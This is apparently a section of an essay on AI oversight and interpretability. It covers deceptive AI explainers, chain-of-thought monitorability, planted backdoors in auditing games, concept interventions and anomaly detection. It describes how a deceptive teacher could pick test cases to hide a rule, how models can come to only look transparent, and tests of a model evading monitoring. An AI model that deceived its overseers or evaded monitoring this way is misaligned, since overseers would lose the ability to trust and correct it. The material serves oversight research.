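Olah has found that stronger image networks have clearer concepts than weaker ones, and he expects this trend to continue up to roughly human ability. Beyond that, he thinks the concepts will still be crisp but increasingly alien. If so, microscope AI would depend most on teaching when people had the most to learn from the models. Hubinger thinks the concepts might not become harder to interpret if AI assistants helped people understand them, but people would then have to trust those assistants as teachers.

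### When the teacher is wrong or dishonest

Someone can learn an explanation of a machine perfectly and still misunderstand the machine, because the explanation may be wrong. Suppose a bank's program refuses loans mainly because of an applicant's postcode, which is illegal where the bank operates. A language model's incorrect explanation is that the program compares income with debt. The two rules agree on 94% of applicants, so an auditor who learns the explanation will predict most decisions correctly, dismiss the rest as noise, and approve the program.

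The explanation could be an honest mistake, because a model's sincere report can leave out the process that produces its behaviour. A deceptive teacher is harder to catch. If a mistaken teacher picks test cases at random, about 6% of them will expose the error, but a deceptive teacher can hide the postcode rule by choosing only applicants on whom the two rules agree, so the auditor will score 100%.

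Someone overseeing an AI can't rely on feeling that she has understood its concepts. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations and asked people afterwards how much they had learned from their conversation partner and whether it had "lied or made things up". The share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people suspected it of lying (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

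The quantity of information seems to have mattered more. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made about 12, and people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An overseer who receives a long, fluent and detailed explanation will therefore probably feel informed whether or not it is true.

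The participants were discussing policy, not trying to learn how a machine works. The researchers also did not randomly assign accurate and inaccurate claims, so the associations don't isolate the effect of accuracy. A professional auditor with access to records might do better than someone in a 14-minute chat. The AI's effect on opinions faded from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when the researchers followed up five to ten months later, but that would be little help to an overseer who had to approve a plan the same afternoon.

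Kim and colleagues accept that teaching in conversation may be unsuitable for a model that successfully deceives people. A conversation can also miss important behaviour that doesn't come up in it. For auditing and other high-stakes work, they recommend methods that examine the model's internal workings. They think people have a chance to catch up now, while most models are still largely cooperative.

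Developers also rely on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A person or another program can monitor this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought can be monitored, compared with earlier models.

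OpenAI explains in its safety overview that the evidence for this finding comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its alignment evaluations overall, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The results therefore don't show that Astra misleads people in ordinary use, but they do show that a more capable model can be harder to oversee through what it writes. An overseer who relies on a model's explanations of its own concepts should take that into account.

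### Lessons that bypass the model's account

One safeguard is to build the lesson from the model's activations, so that people don't have to rely on the model's own explanations. In the AlphaZero study, researchers extracted concepts from inside the network, since AlphaZero can't explain them in words, and taught them to chess players. Orgad and colleagues cite this study and a 2025 safety audit of Claude, in which Anthropic analysed the model's activations, as examples of interpretability with a demonstrated use. However, the chess players were not overseeing AlphaZero, and in the audit specialists examined the model themselves.

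Activations still have to be interpreted, which can introduce errors. An activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, resembles the reporter in the vault because its developers can score its training answers only where they can check the truth. On harder questions, it might report what the activations contain, or only what a person would expect them to contain. Concept vectors avoid this problem, but a person still has to work out what each vector means.

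If developers train a model to look right in their interpretability tools, they may end up with one that only looks transparent, as Olah and his co-authors have warned. It is safer to keep at least some of the tools out of training and use them only for checking. Most of these methods also require a model's weights, and Orgad and colleagues note that the companies behind the most powerful models often keep those private. An outside auditor may have only the model's answers to examine.

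### Tests that the teacher does not set

The bank's auditor could protect herself by asking someone else to choose the test cases. A colleague who suspected the postcode rule could pick applicants with the same income and debt from different postcodes, and a few of these would be enough to confirm the rule or rule it out. If nobody suspected it, the auditor would have to rely on random cases. These work for a rule that affects 6% of cases but much less well for a rare one. If the rule affects 1 case in 1,000, a test of 300 random cases has only about a 26% chance of including an affected case.

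Researchers have tried versions of this safeguard. Baer and colleagues could score people against the truth because they had invented the AI themselves. Hubinger describes an *auditing game* that Olah's team used to measure its progress. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong. In both cases someone knows the right answer and the teacher has no control over the test. A second program can also find test cases that the system under examination would not supply. The amateur who beat KataGo had help from a program that searched for KataGo's weakness.

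Such tests have the same limit as the trusted operator in the vault. People can plant only flaws they can think of, and finding those doesn't guarantee finding flaws that depend on knowledge only the machine has. Teaching could extend the tests' range, because a tester who had learned some of the machine's concepts could plant subtler flaws.

### Changing the concept to see what happens

The third safeguard is to change the concept inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes as the lesson predicts. If the bank's program compares income with debt, altering its internal representation of debt should change its decisions, and altering its representation of the postcode should not. Anthropic's researchers swapped concepts such as "spider" and "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its answers often changed to match. The same check can expose an incomplete account. In their experiment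 on line lengths, the swap changed the length that the model reported but not where it broke its lines.

A successful intervention shows that a concept affects behaviour, but other concepts may affect it too. The program might use both debt and postcode, and an auditor who tested only debt would get the result the misleading explanation had led her to expect. She should also measure how much the program's decisions still vary when she holds the taught concepts fixed. If applicants with the same income and debt still get different decisions, the lesson is incomplete.

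Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers would alter a model's internal workings while it explained what it was doing. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers could observe. They propose this as a direction for research and report no trial. Contradictions would also be hard to interpret, because an honest model with poor knowledge of its own workings would contradict itself too.

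The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, later took up an approach that requires less human understanding. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the diamond example and tries to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to. The proposed system would raise an alarm when the model reaches its prediction through an unusual internal process, even if the predicted footage looks normal. An overseer could respond to the alarm without knowing the concept behind it. But a clever new way of protecting the diamond would also be unusual, so somebody would have to judge which unusual cases were good and which were bad, and an overseer who had learned the relevant concepts would be better able to do that.

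None of the experiments described so far tests whether overseers make better decisions after they learn a machine's concept. An experiment could give two groups of overseers the same 200 plans from a system, including 20 harmful ones that look as good as the rest. One group would first learn the concept from the system's activations, while the other would spend the same time studying its past plans and their results. Suppose the taught group rejected 14 of the harmful plans and the other group rejected 6. This would show better oversight only if the taught group did not also reject many more of the 180 sound plans, since people who have just learned about a hidden danger may start to see it where it doesn't exist. A third group could learn from a teacher that deliberately left out the dangerous part of the concept. If these overseers approved more harmful plans than people who had no lesson,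 and felt just as confident, the researchers could measure how much of the damage each safeguard prevented.
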